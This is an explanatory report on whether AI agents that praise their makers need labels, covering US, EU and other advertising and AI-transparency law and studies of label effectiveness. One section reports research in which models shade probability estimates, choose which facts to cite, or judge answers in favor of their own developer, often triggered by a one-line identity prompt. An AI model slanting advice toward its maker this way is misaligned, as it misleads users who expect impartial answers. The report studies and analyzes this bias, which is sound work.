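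A disclosure rule limited to payment would miss much of this unprompted praise. The FTC's Endorsement Guides are broader because they also cover material connections other than payment. Brindle built Ada and runs its account, however the praise came about. If readers would take the post as Ada's own opinion, Brindle should disclose the tie even if nobody asked for the post. The disclosure could describe Ada as "an AI agent run by Brindle," which is accurate in every case, whereas "sponsored" may not be.

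The message must still be promotional and come from the seller's side. The company's choice of which essays to feature can connect the message to the seller, because staff who pick out Ada's most favorable essay are acting much like a manufacturer that features a customer's review on its homepage.

The answer is less clear if a hobbyist builds an agent on Brindle's model and has no other contact with the company. Brindle did not request or publish the agent's praise, and the hobbyist received nothing for it. If Brindle's training produced the praise, then in a sense it came from the seller, but the Guides do not address that kind of source. Holding Brindle responsible for every such post would greatly extend the existing rules, especially if Brindle did not know that the model tended to praise the company.

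### Do models favor the companies that built them?

Lehr and colleagues gave models lists of positive and negative words and told them to write one of two names beside each word. A model with no preference would make the choice that favors its own name about half the time. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o made that choice for 98% of the words when the other name was Gemini, Google's model, and 90% when it was Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 also favored their own names, for 87% to 97% of the words.

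The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software use a model. The results were 53% and 51%, statistically no different from chance. In the API, GPT-4o had no system prompt identifying which model it was. When the researchers added one line identifying it as ChatGPT, the figures rose to 94% and 91%. When the line falsely identified it as the rival, they fell below 1%.

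The effect extended to companies. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google for 98% of the words when a prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but for 10% when a prompt identified it as a competitor. The results for chief executives were mixed. Even when identified as ChatGPT, GPT-4o favored OpenAI's Sam Altman over Google's Sundar Pichai for only 38% of the words.

To test something closer to customer advice than word sorting, the researchers also posed as a software executive and asked for ratings of a proposed security product. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it gave the product an average of 5.74 on a seven-point scale if GPT powered it and 5.62 if Gemini did. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, the averages were 5.60 and 5.88. These differences are statistically clear but small. The researchers ran 24 such comparisons, covering job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot,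 and in 20 of them the models favored the option that matched the identity in their prompt. The other four all involved Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed no preference in three and the opposite preference in one. Telling the models to be "neutral and unbiased" made almost no difference.

The one-line prompt matters most for companies that run agents. An agent's system prompt often contains a line like "You are Ada, an AI agent made by Brindle", and the person who wrote it would not think of it as an instruction to advertise. The experiments suggest that such a line can shift what a model writes about the company it names. The researchers found the same effect with an invented model, Kingo, and its invented developer, so the company need not be famous.

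Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested newer models on more realistic questions. In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. A lower figure makes the investment look better. The researchers changed only the company's name. For each model, they compared 3,000 answers to prompts naming its own developer with 15,000 to prompts naming one of five other companies.

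Claude Opus 4.7's average estimate was 6.5 percentage points lower when the user named Anthropic. The gap was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shifted by a point or less in either direction, depending on the wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 1.2 points higher when the user named Google, a slight bias against its own developer.

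Arguably, the user was really asking about the named company, so the name should affect the answer. In a second test, the user instead asked how likely any company was to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) with language models, and the company's name appeared only as a tag on a post criticizing such models. Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Opus 4.8 behaved similarly. Opus 4.6's gap was much smaller and came almost entirely from one wording. The GPT models again showed no change, and Gemini's estimate was about 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google.

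The bias can also affect which facts a model includes. In a third test, a user with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One paper argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, which makes a dull job look less risky. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so a reader of any one answer would have no reason to suspect a bias. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic. The other models mentioned a conflict less than 1% of the time. The GPT models showed no bias in this test either, and Gemini showed a slight one against Google.

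In the fourth test, coding agents chose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models. On a set of mathematics questions, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labeled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favored the GPT-4o label on a set of general questions but not on the mathematics. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias from both.

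For disclosure purposes, the evidence is thin. None of these tests had a model write a public post about its maker, and all three developers have since released newer models. Betley and colleagues call the own-company bias small and warn that they developed most of their tests using Claude models, which may exaggerate Claude's bias relative to the others. The neutral result for GPT models may mean that they have no preference for OpenAI, or that these questions did not bring it out.

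Anthropic has published results from a test of whether its models rate transcripts higher when told that Claude wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of one of the company's system cards (the safety reports that developers release with their models), the increase was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more favoritism. The test measures bias toward Claude's writing, so a good score is weak evidence that a model won't favor Anthropic in advice about jobs or investments.

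Models can favor a brand because it is famous, regardless of who built the model. In the skincare experiments in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose the well-known brand every time when all the products looked identical. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports that the same web page ranks lower in AI search under an invented brand name than under its real one. Fame is a poor explanation for the investment results, because it would have pushed every model toward the same company. But if Brindle is little known, Ada might recommend a famous rival, which would give Brindle a stronger motive to instruct Ada to promote it.

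The tone of a recommendation is also an unreliable sign of sponsorship. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to product questions. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. A chatbot that writes "I'd buy this one" is therefore not necessarily promoting a sponsor.

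### What developers promise about their own interests

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. It also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

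These promises cover only deliberate training and OpenAI's own system prompts. OpenAI concedes that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec. The promise about system prompts also does not cover other companies' products. OpenAI lets outside developers steer a model's point of view within safety limits, so Brindle could build Ada on an OpenAI model and tell it to favor Brindle.

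OpenAI has released a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. These tests could catch a model that openly pushes OpenAI's subscriptions, but they would probably miss a three-point shift in a probability estimate, which Betley and colleagues measured with thousands of answers per model.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its models to have. It says Anthropic does not want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help users and operators, and it also calls Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success". Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce some of the training data.

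Betley and colleagues suggest that passages about Anthropic's mission and success could teach Claude to favor the company despite the instruction not to. OpenAI's Model Spec expressly rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself. This difference between the documents is consistent with the test results, but the two companies' training differs in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that either document caused the results. The researchers think Anthropic probably did not intend the bias, which matters because the FTC's newest theory of deception depends on what a company meant its model to do.

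### The FTC's proposal on steered answers

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require changes to AI outputs. Like the Endorsement Guides, the statement would be nonbinding guidance.

The law firm Steptoe explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have marketed their systems as giving the best answer reasonably achievable, and people have come to trust them. The FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time, and concludes that users expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. A company that intentionally steers answers toward another goal without adequate disclosure is therefore likely to be deceiving its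 users, whatever its motive. Under this theory, ordinary mistakes caused by a model's technical limits are not deceptive.

The proposal is mainly about ideology. Its example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in factual answers. In its announcement, the FTC refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and criticizes Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it believes may pressure companies to alter accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination. The FTC argues that complying with such a law would not excuse deception, and that federal law would override the state law where the two conflict.

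A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims. Steptoe quotes the FTC's example of a clear and conspicuous statement that a system is "designed to produce outputs that prioritize certain objectives over what users request". Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), says a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that the company later moved into the fine print probably would not be either. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

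Several groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) also objects on free-speech grounds and criticizes the FTC for identifying no false advertisement or deceived consumer. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations also sought withdrawal. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objects to the premise that removing bias is deceptive and makes systems less accurate.

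Free Press (2026) stresses that the FTC must still satisfy every part of its deception test. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees with the proposal that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives materially different from those they would expect, but thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual analysis.

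The comment period closed on July 31. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a regulation tracker, then listed the FTC as processing the responses. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

Commercial self-promotion fits the proposal's logic, even though the FTC's examples are political. Inside Privacy (2026) describes the target as "undisclosed ideological or other objectives". Suppose a user asks Brindle's chatbot for the best coding tool, and Brindle has secretly tuned the chatbot to recommend Brindle's own. The user wanted the best product, Brindle substituted a different aim, and the answer is likely to affect a purchase. This case is easier than a dispute over historical facts because the FTC wouldn't have to decide which political account is accurate, and commercial speech has less constitutional protection than political speech.

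The theory fits less well if nobody at Brindle decided to favor the tool, because an accidental bias from training resembles the technical errors that the proposal excludes. The theory also depends on what users expect from an answer to their own question. Someone who scrolls past Ada's post hasn't asked Ada anything, and Brindle may never have promised that Ada was neutral. The Endorsement Guides suit that post better. Grok's praise of Elon Musk could raise both issues, because Grok gave it in answers to individual users that everyone else could read.

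### Disclosing whom an agent serves

Labels on individual messages work best when a company can identify the messages it paid for. *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* (Pachal, 2026) argues that the harder question is whom the agent serves. In research Pachal cites, about a quarter of the pages cited by three AI services carried a commercial disclosure, and 86% of answers cited at least one such page. If the services repeated those disclosures, nearly every shopping answer would have a label and the labels would mean little. Pachal compares the AI to a hired researcher, whom nobody would ask to label every brochure consulted. The comparison works only if the researcher isn't employed by one of the companies that produced the brochures.

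Sayyed's principle would have companies disclose an AI system's objectives when users wouldn't expect them. Camargo wants auditors to examine the whole system that produces an answer, not only the model. One method is attestation, which uses cryptography to prove which software a server is running.

Suppose an agent's system prompt reads, "You are Ada, an AI agent made by Brindle. Answer questions about programming." Nobody told Ada to advertise, but it recommends Brindle's tool more often than a neutral reviewer would.

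If Brindle had to disclose its objectives, it could truthfully say that it has never told Ada to promote anything. That would reassure readers who had reason to be cautious. Attestation could confirm that Ada's prompt contains no advertising instruction, but it would not reveal a bias from training or show which posts Brindle's staff had deleted.

A disclosure of loyalty works better. "Brindle built and runs Ada, and sells one of the tools it discusses" is true whether the praise came from an instruction, a prompt, training or selection, and Brindle doesn't need to know which. The disclosure for the hobbyist's agent would name both the hobbyist and the company whose model it uses, at least when it recommends that company's products. Either disclosure still has to appear with the recommendation, not just in a profile.

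Knowing whom Ada serves does not tell readers how much to discount its advice. Brindle could measure that by adapting the identity test that Lehr and colleagues used. For example, it might ask Ada 1,000 questions about choosing a coding tool, then ask them again with a prompt naming a rival as Ada's maker. If Ada recommended Brindle's tool in 46% of the first set and 34% of the second, the line identifying its maker would account for the difference of about 12 percentage points.

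If training biased Ada toward Brindle's name, the bias could show up in both sets, so Brindle should also ask other companies' models the same questions. Those models might disagree with Ada for legitimate reasons, such as knowing less about the tool, which makes this comparison harder to interpret. Brindle could publish the results beside its disclosure or try to remove the bias, perhaps by hiding product names while Ada compares test results. If Brindle found the 12-point gap and did nothing while advertising Ada as impartial, it would have a hard time arguing that Ada's next recommendation in its favor was unintentional.

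## Which laws require a label on the machine, and which on the sponsor?

The FTC's rules on undisclosed ties mostly concern disclosing the seller behind Ada's posts, not that Ada is software. Lawmakers elsewhere have tended to require one disclosure or the other. Most laws written with AI in mind require only a label on the machine, so a company can comply with one of them without telling readers who is selling to them.

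### The European Union's duty to reveal the machine

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Two duties in its Article 50, which took effect on August 2, 2026, matter most here. The first covers AI systems that interact with people and falls on the "provider", the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The second covers AI-written text on matters of public interest and falls on the "deployer", the company that uses the system under its own authority. These terms correspond roughly to developer and operator, and Brindle is both.

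Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). These guidelines from the EU's executive body are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on July 20, but they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The download page, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted.

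Article 50(1) requires a provider to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange, which the machine may start and which can be as short as one message and one reply. Its examples include bots on social networks. The duty therefore applies to Ada when it answers strangers, and probably whenever it posts on an account where people can reply and get an answer.

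Article 50(1) probably doesn't cover Claude's Corner, even though the model writes the essays, because staff publish them by hand. The Commission excludes cases where another person passes the AI's output on to the reader. It also warns companies not to avoid the duty by pointing to the mere possibility of human review. If Ada posts automatically, it makes no difference that an employee could have stopped the post.

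Providers need no label where the machine is obvious, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers. Ada writes about coding too, but on a public network where anyone may read it. A vague word such as "assistant" does not count as a label, and neither does a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* suggests that an unmistakable name such as "Robot Buddy" could often be enough, but concedes that regulators may disagree. Even on that view, the name "Ada" would not be enough.

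The Commission also wants AI agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", which adds a sponsor label to the machine label. An authority could use this passage against an agent that discloses that it is software but hides its owner. Brindle would have a reasonable defence, though. Article 50(1) itself mentions only the fact that people are interacting with an AI system, and the Commission's examples for agents are mostly tasks like making bookings, negotiating contracts and managing correspondence. Someone negotiating with an agent plainly needs to know whom it represents, but a court might or might not extend that reasoning to someone reading a post.

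Article 50 applies to a provider based outside the EU if people use its system's output there, although incidental or unforeseeable use alone does not trigger the duty. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

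Article 50(4) requires a deployer to disclose its use of AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission reads this broadly. It includes opinions as well as facts, on subjects from politics and public health to scientific and cultural developments that people may want to debate. An essay about whether an AI can be sentient would probably qualify, though a company need not label essays it published before August 2.

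Ordinary advertising copy falls outside this duty unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Article 50(4) therefore requires a label on Ada's essay on AI regulation but not on Ada's praise for a coding tool. This distinction makes sense for a law aimed at misinformation, but it gives the more openly commercial text lighter treatment. Article 50(1) covers much of this gap when Ada can answer replies.

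Providers must also mark AI output in a form that software can detect, and those with systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to do so. Readers can't see these marks, and short posts may not have them. The EU's voluntary code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) from watermarking, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

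### Can a company's own review remove the label?

Article 50(4) has an exception designed with publishers in mind. A deployer need not label text on matters of public interest if someone has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Anthropic's staff read each Claude's Corner essay before posting it, so the newsletter is a good test of how much review the exception requires.

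Anthropic's arrangement meets part of the first condition. The European Commission describes editorial control as authority to approve, alter or reject the substance of a text. Anthropic's promise not to edit the essays is not a major obstacle, since an editor who only accepts or rejects still decides what appears. The high bar for vetoes is a bigger problem, because the Commission requires reviewers with relevant knowledge to engage with the substance and treats fact-checking as the minimum. Staff who look only for dangerous or embarrassing content, and leave mistakes alone because the essay is the model's own work, would not meet that requirement.

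The second condition is easier to meet. Anthropic states that the model does not speak on its behalf, but newspapers regularly take legal responsibility for columns they disagree with. The company would have to accept that responsibility and make its identity and contact details easy to find. If it used the exception, it could not rely on the disclaimer to avoid answering for a false claim.

A company also needs proof of its review. According to Paul Weiss, signatories to the code of practice must document their review process, and about 190 organisations had signed by July 31. The exception also lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after a person has signed off. If an editor approves a draft and the company then asks the model to polish the argument, the company must have the draft reviewed again or add a label.

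Claude's Corner doesn't need the exception, because readers already know that a model writes it. The exception is more useful to a company that would rather not disclose that it used AI. Under Article 50(4), Brindle could ask Ada for an essay against a proposed AI law, have its policy staff check every fact, accept editorial responsibility and publish the essay without an AI label. The exception relies on an editor to protect readers from bad information, but it doesn't require the editor to be independent of the company that benefits from the essay.

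### New York, California, India and China

Since June 9, 2026, New York has required advertisers to conspicuously disclose the use of a "synthetic performer", the kind of invented human character that Protzmann discusses. According to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), the performer's presence triggers the duty, whether or not the advertisement is misleading.

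According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), the statute's definition covers only visual or audiovisual performances, so Ada's text posts are outside it. If Brindle made a video in which a realistic human "Ada" praised the tool, the video would need a label. That label would disclose that the performer is artificial, but not who the advertiser is. Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) adds that the law applies to any company whose advertisements reach New York consumers, wherever it is based. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) lists civil penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which are small sums for a national campaign.

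The EU similarly requires labels on deep fakes, which can include a realistic but invented consumer in a product video. Gleiss Lutz warns, however, that a correctly labeled AI-generated celebrity testimonial can still break consumer law if it leads people to think the celebrity endorsed the product.

California's bot law covers text, but its intent requirement makes it narrow. As enacted in 2018, it prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also aim to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

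A prosecutor would have a lot to prove. If Ada's account never disclosed that Ada was software, but its test results were accurate, Brindle could argue that it had deceived nobody about the content. The law also defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the posts are not the result of a person. Brindle could dispute that Ada's account fits this definition if its staff chose and posted each of Ada's essays. Assembly Bill 410, introduced in 2025, proposed a simpler duty for people using bots, who would have to make sure the bots identified themselves at first contact and answered truthfully when asked.

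India's rule comes from the Advertising Standards Council of India, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. According to *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026), the council's 2021 guidelines require virtual influencers to disclose that consumers "are not interacting with a real human being". They also require influencers to label posts when they have a material connection with the advertiser, so a virtual influencer may need both disclosures. The council had lifelike computer-generated characters in mind, so it isn't clear whether a text-only agent with a human name counts as a virtual influencer.

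China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. According to Rijo, they require visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video. They also cover text from services that imitate human conversation or writing, and people who post AI-generated material online must declare it. China's measures are the broadest of the four because they apply based on how content was made, whether or not it involves a sale, a human likeness or an intent to deceive. Like the laws of New York and California, they do not require a label identifying a commercial sponsor.

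### Laws that look for the seller

The EU's main protection against hidden sponsorship, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, is older than any of these laws. It lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to show that they affected anyone's purchase. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. Another is falsely claiming or creating the impression that a trader is not acting for business purposes, or falsely posing as a consumer.

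The first ban, on unlabelled paid content, depends on payment. In a 2021 case about an article in the magazine *Grazia* promoting a shopping event at the retailer Peek & Cloppenburg, the Court of Justice ruled that payment does not have to be money. Free use of photographs can count if it has a definite link to the article. If Brindle gave a programming site free subscriptions in return for running one of Ada's articles, the site would have to make the arrangement clear. When Brindle publishes the same article on Ada's own account, it has paid nobody, so the ban fits poorly.

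The second ban fits Ada better. An account that appears to belong to an unaffiliated programmer or software agent gives the impression that no business is behind the praise. The directive also treats a practice as misleading if the trader fails to identify its commercial intent, the context does not make that intent apparent, and the omission is likely to affect a consumer's decision. Both provisions regulate the trader, so the speaker does not have to be human.

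The United Kingdom kept these rules after leaving the EU and restated them in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking them, without first going to court. The Act also bans fake reviews, meaning consumer reviews that purport to reflect a person's genuine experience but do not. An agent that posed as a satisfied customer would also break that ban and the American rule on fake reviews.

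On November 11, 2026, the European Commission announced its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would repeal the EU directive and move its substance into a regulation, which would let the Commission enforce some of it directly, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, so Brindle still has to follow the directive.

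The proposal would require influencers to label each commercial message with the word "advertisement" or the phrase "commercial collaboration". Brands would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that their influencers complied. But the proposal defines influencer marketing as the work of traders who use their popularity to promote products "in exchange for payment". Ada is not a trader and receives no payment, so the influencer rule would probably not cover an agent that promotes its own developer. Disclosure would then depend on the general duty to reveal commercial intent.

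Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposed Digital Fairness Act also deals with AI agents acting on people's behalf. An agent that buys a train ticket for a customer raises different questions from one that advertises its maker. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

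### Two posts with half a label each

Suppose Brindle sells its coding tool under the name Patchwell, so that naming the tool does not reveal the company. Ada has tested six tools and posts the result in two versions, from an account that gives no other information and can answer replies. The first reads, "Written by AI. I ran six coding tools on 50 tasks, and Patchwell completed the most." The second reads, "From Brindle: I ran six coding tools on 50 tasks, and our Patchwell completed the most."

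| Law | "Written by AI", no company named | Brindle named, machine not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Probably satisfies the Article's wording; does not follow the Commission's guidance on agents | Does not satisfy it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), on text | No label needed for an ordinary product claim | No label needed for an ordinary product claim |
| New York's synthetic-performer law | Does not apply to text | Does not apply to text |
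| California's bot law, 2018 text | Satisfies it | Probably no breach without intent to mislead |
| India's influencer guidelines, if they cover Ada | Satisfies the machine rule only | Fails the machine rule; may also need an approved advertising label |
| China's labelling measures, if Brindle posts there | Probably satisfies them | Does not satisfy them |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably a breach | Satisfies the duty to reveal commercial intent |
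| UK Act of 2024 | Probably a breach | Satisfies the duty to reveal commercial intent |

The first post does well under the laws written for AI but badly under consumer law. It would also fail the FTC's requirement to disclose a material connection, which the second post would probably meet. The first post's label, "Written by AI", is also ambiguous, because it could describe a post that a human programmer drafted with a chatbot. Someone who replied to Ada expecting that programmer to answer would not know that they were dealing with a machine, which is what Article 50(1) is meant to reveal.

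The second post would cause little trouble in the United States. In the EU it could lead to a fine under the AI Act, even though it discloses the sponsor, which is probably what matters most to a buyer. The words "I ran" also suggest a human author, which makes it harder to argue that the post obviously came from a machine.

The disclosure "I'm an AI agent run by Brindle, which sells Patchwell" would satisfy the rules in nearly every row of the table, but some rules call for specific words. India's council expects advertisers to choose from approved labels such as "Ad" or "Sponsored", and the influencer rule in the Digital Fairness Act would prescribe its own wording. If Brindle ever came under that rule, it would have to add "advertisement", even though the original sentence explains the relationship better.

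### How much can an American law compel?

American legislators could not simply copy Article 50. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak, so Brindle could object to a compulsory label on Ada's writing. It is not settled whether everything a model produces is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbots' output was speech. An essay that Brindle's staff have chosen and published is easier to classify as speech, because choosing what to publish is itself a form of expression.

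The government has the most freedom to require disclosures in advertisements. Ohio disciplined a lawyer, Philip Zauderer, whose newspaper advertisement promised women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under the ruling, a government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and are not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

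A requirement to add "run by Brindle" to Ada's sales posts easily fits the *Zauderer* test, because the label is true and hiding the tie can deceive readers. "Written by AI" is just as factual, but leaving it out is less likely to deceive readers who wouldn't care who wrote an accurate test report. In a 2014 case about country-of-origin labels on meat, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the test can also apply to disclosures with purposes other than preventing deception. That ruling helps a state that wants to require AI labels, though other courts don't have to follow it.

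*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) shows the limits of the *Zauderer* test. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. The Court found that requirement unjustified and too burdensome, observing that a billboard reading "Choose Life" might need a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages.

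The wording of a machine label therefore matters. "An AI model wrote this essay" states a fact that nobody at Anthropic would dispute. A compulsory notice that "this system has no feelings or opinions" would be much more like the notice about abortion, because it would force the company to take a side on a question it regards as open, and which Claude's first essay discusses. Length matters too, since a long statement attached to every two-line reply could drown out the reply.

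Ada's essay against a proposed AI law is harder to classify, especially if it ends with a link to Patchwell. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom manufacturer's pamphlets as commercial speech even though they discussed venereal disease, a matter of public concern. The Court relied on the combination of the pamphlets' advertising format, their references to products, and the company's economic motive for mailing them. An essay with no link and no mention of Patchwell would have only the economic motive, which newspapers also have.

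Brindle might argue that the essay's argument and its sales link are inseparable, so both deserve full protection. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), when it struck down a North Carolina law requiring professional fundraisers to reveal, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached the charities. A year later, in a case about a Tupperware party in a student dormitory, it rejected the argument because the sellers could have talked about home economics without making a sales pitch. Brindle could likewise publish a political essay without a sales link.

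A state could probably require a short sponsor label next to the link, or on an essay that promoted the tool throughout. Requiring one on the political essay alone would be riskier. The Court protected anonymous leaflets about a school tax in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), although it has since upheld sponsor disclaimers on some election advertisements. A label saying "run by Brindle" could be a middle course. The Court noted in *Riley* that a state could still require fundraisers to reveal that they were professionals, which is a similar kind of fact about the speaker.

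A general duty to label AI-written essays, like the one in Article 50(4), would be the hardest to defend because it would apply to noncommercial speech. Even for advertisements, the Court in NIFLA rejected a disclosure whose justification was "purely hypothetical". To defend a machine label, a state would need evidence that unlabelled posts mislead people and that the label helps.

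## Do people notice sponsorship labels, and what do labels change?

Researchers have tested sponsor labels many times, usually by showing people an advertisement that looks like an article or an ordinary post and varying the label. The speakers in these experiments are companies and people, so any conclusion about an agent like Ada is an inference.

Most of the experiments test the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about attempts to persuade them. They build it over their lives from advertisements, salespeople and each other, and use it to decide how to respond to the next attempt. For example, someone who knows that car dealers earn commission may doubt a dealer's claim that a car is the last one in stock.

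This knowledge helps readers only if they recognize that somebody is trying to persuade them. "Brindle fixed this bug in four seconds" may look like a tip from one programmer to another. Once the reader learns that Brindle runs Ada, the same words look like a sales pitch. Friestad and Wright called this a change of meaning. The reader can then discount the claim, look for a second opinion, or accept it anyway because the evidence seems good.

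A label can fail because readers don't see it or don't realize that it means "advertisement". Even readers who understand it may not know how much to discount the message.

### Most readers miss the advertisement

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans gave 242 people two online stories to read, an ordinary article and an advertisement written like one. The advertisement quoted an executive of an invented company. Its label had one of four wordings and one of three positions on the page, which made 12 versions. Only 17 readers, or 7%, identified it as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

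Readers were seven times more likely to identify the advertisement when it was labeled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it was labeled with terms like "brand voice" or "presented by". That ratio is imprecise because so few readers identified the advertisement under any label.

In a second experiment, the researchers tracked readers' eyes. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Only 17% identified the article as advertising, so many must have looked at the label without realizing the article was an ad.

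The FTC staff advise putting a label beside the headline to warn people before they click. The eye-tracking experiment measured what people looked at on a page they had already opened, so its results don't necessarily conflict with that advice. A long article by Ada would probably need a label in both places. In a short post, the opening sentence "I'm an AI agent run by Brindle, which sells this tool" may work better than a separate label because it is part of the text people came to read. None of these experiments tested that kind of disclosure.

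Wojdynski later ran a larger experiment with Michelle Amazeen, reported in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018). They surveyed a representative sample of 800 American adults in early 2017. Most saw a real Bank of America advertisement, a 515-word article about online banking, on a page from Vox, *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. The researchers varied the label's wording and prominence and whether the bank's logo appeared next to it. The less prominent label was in small, light gray type, and the more prominent one was in large type on a red background.

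| Label | Share of readers who recognized the advertisement |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Small gray type | 5.5% |
| Large type on red | 11.0% |
| No logo | 6.6% |
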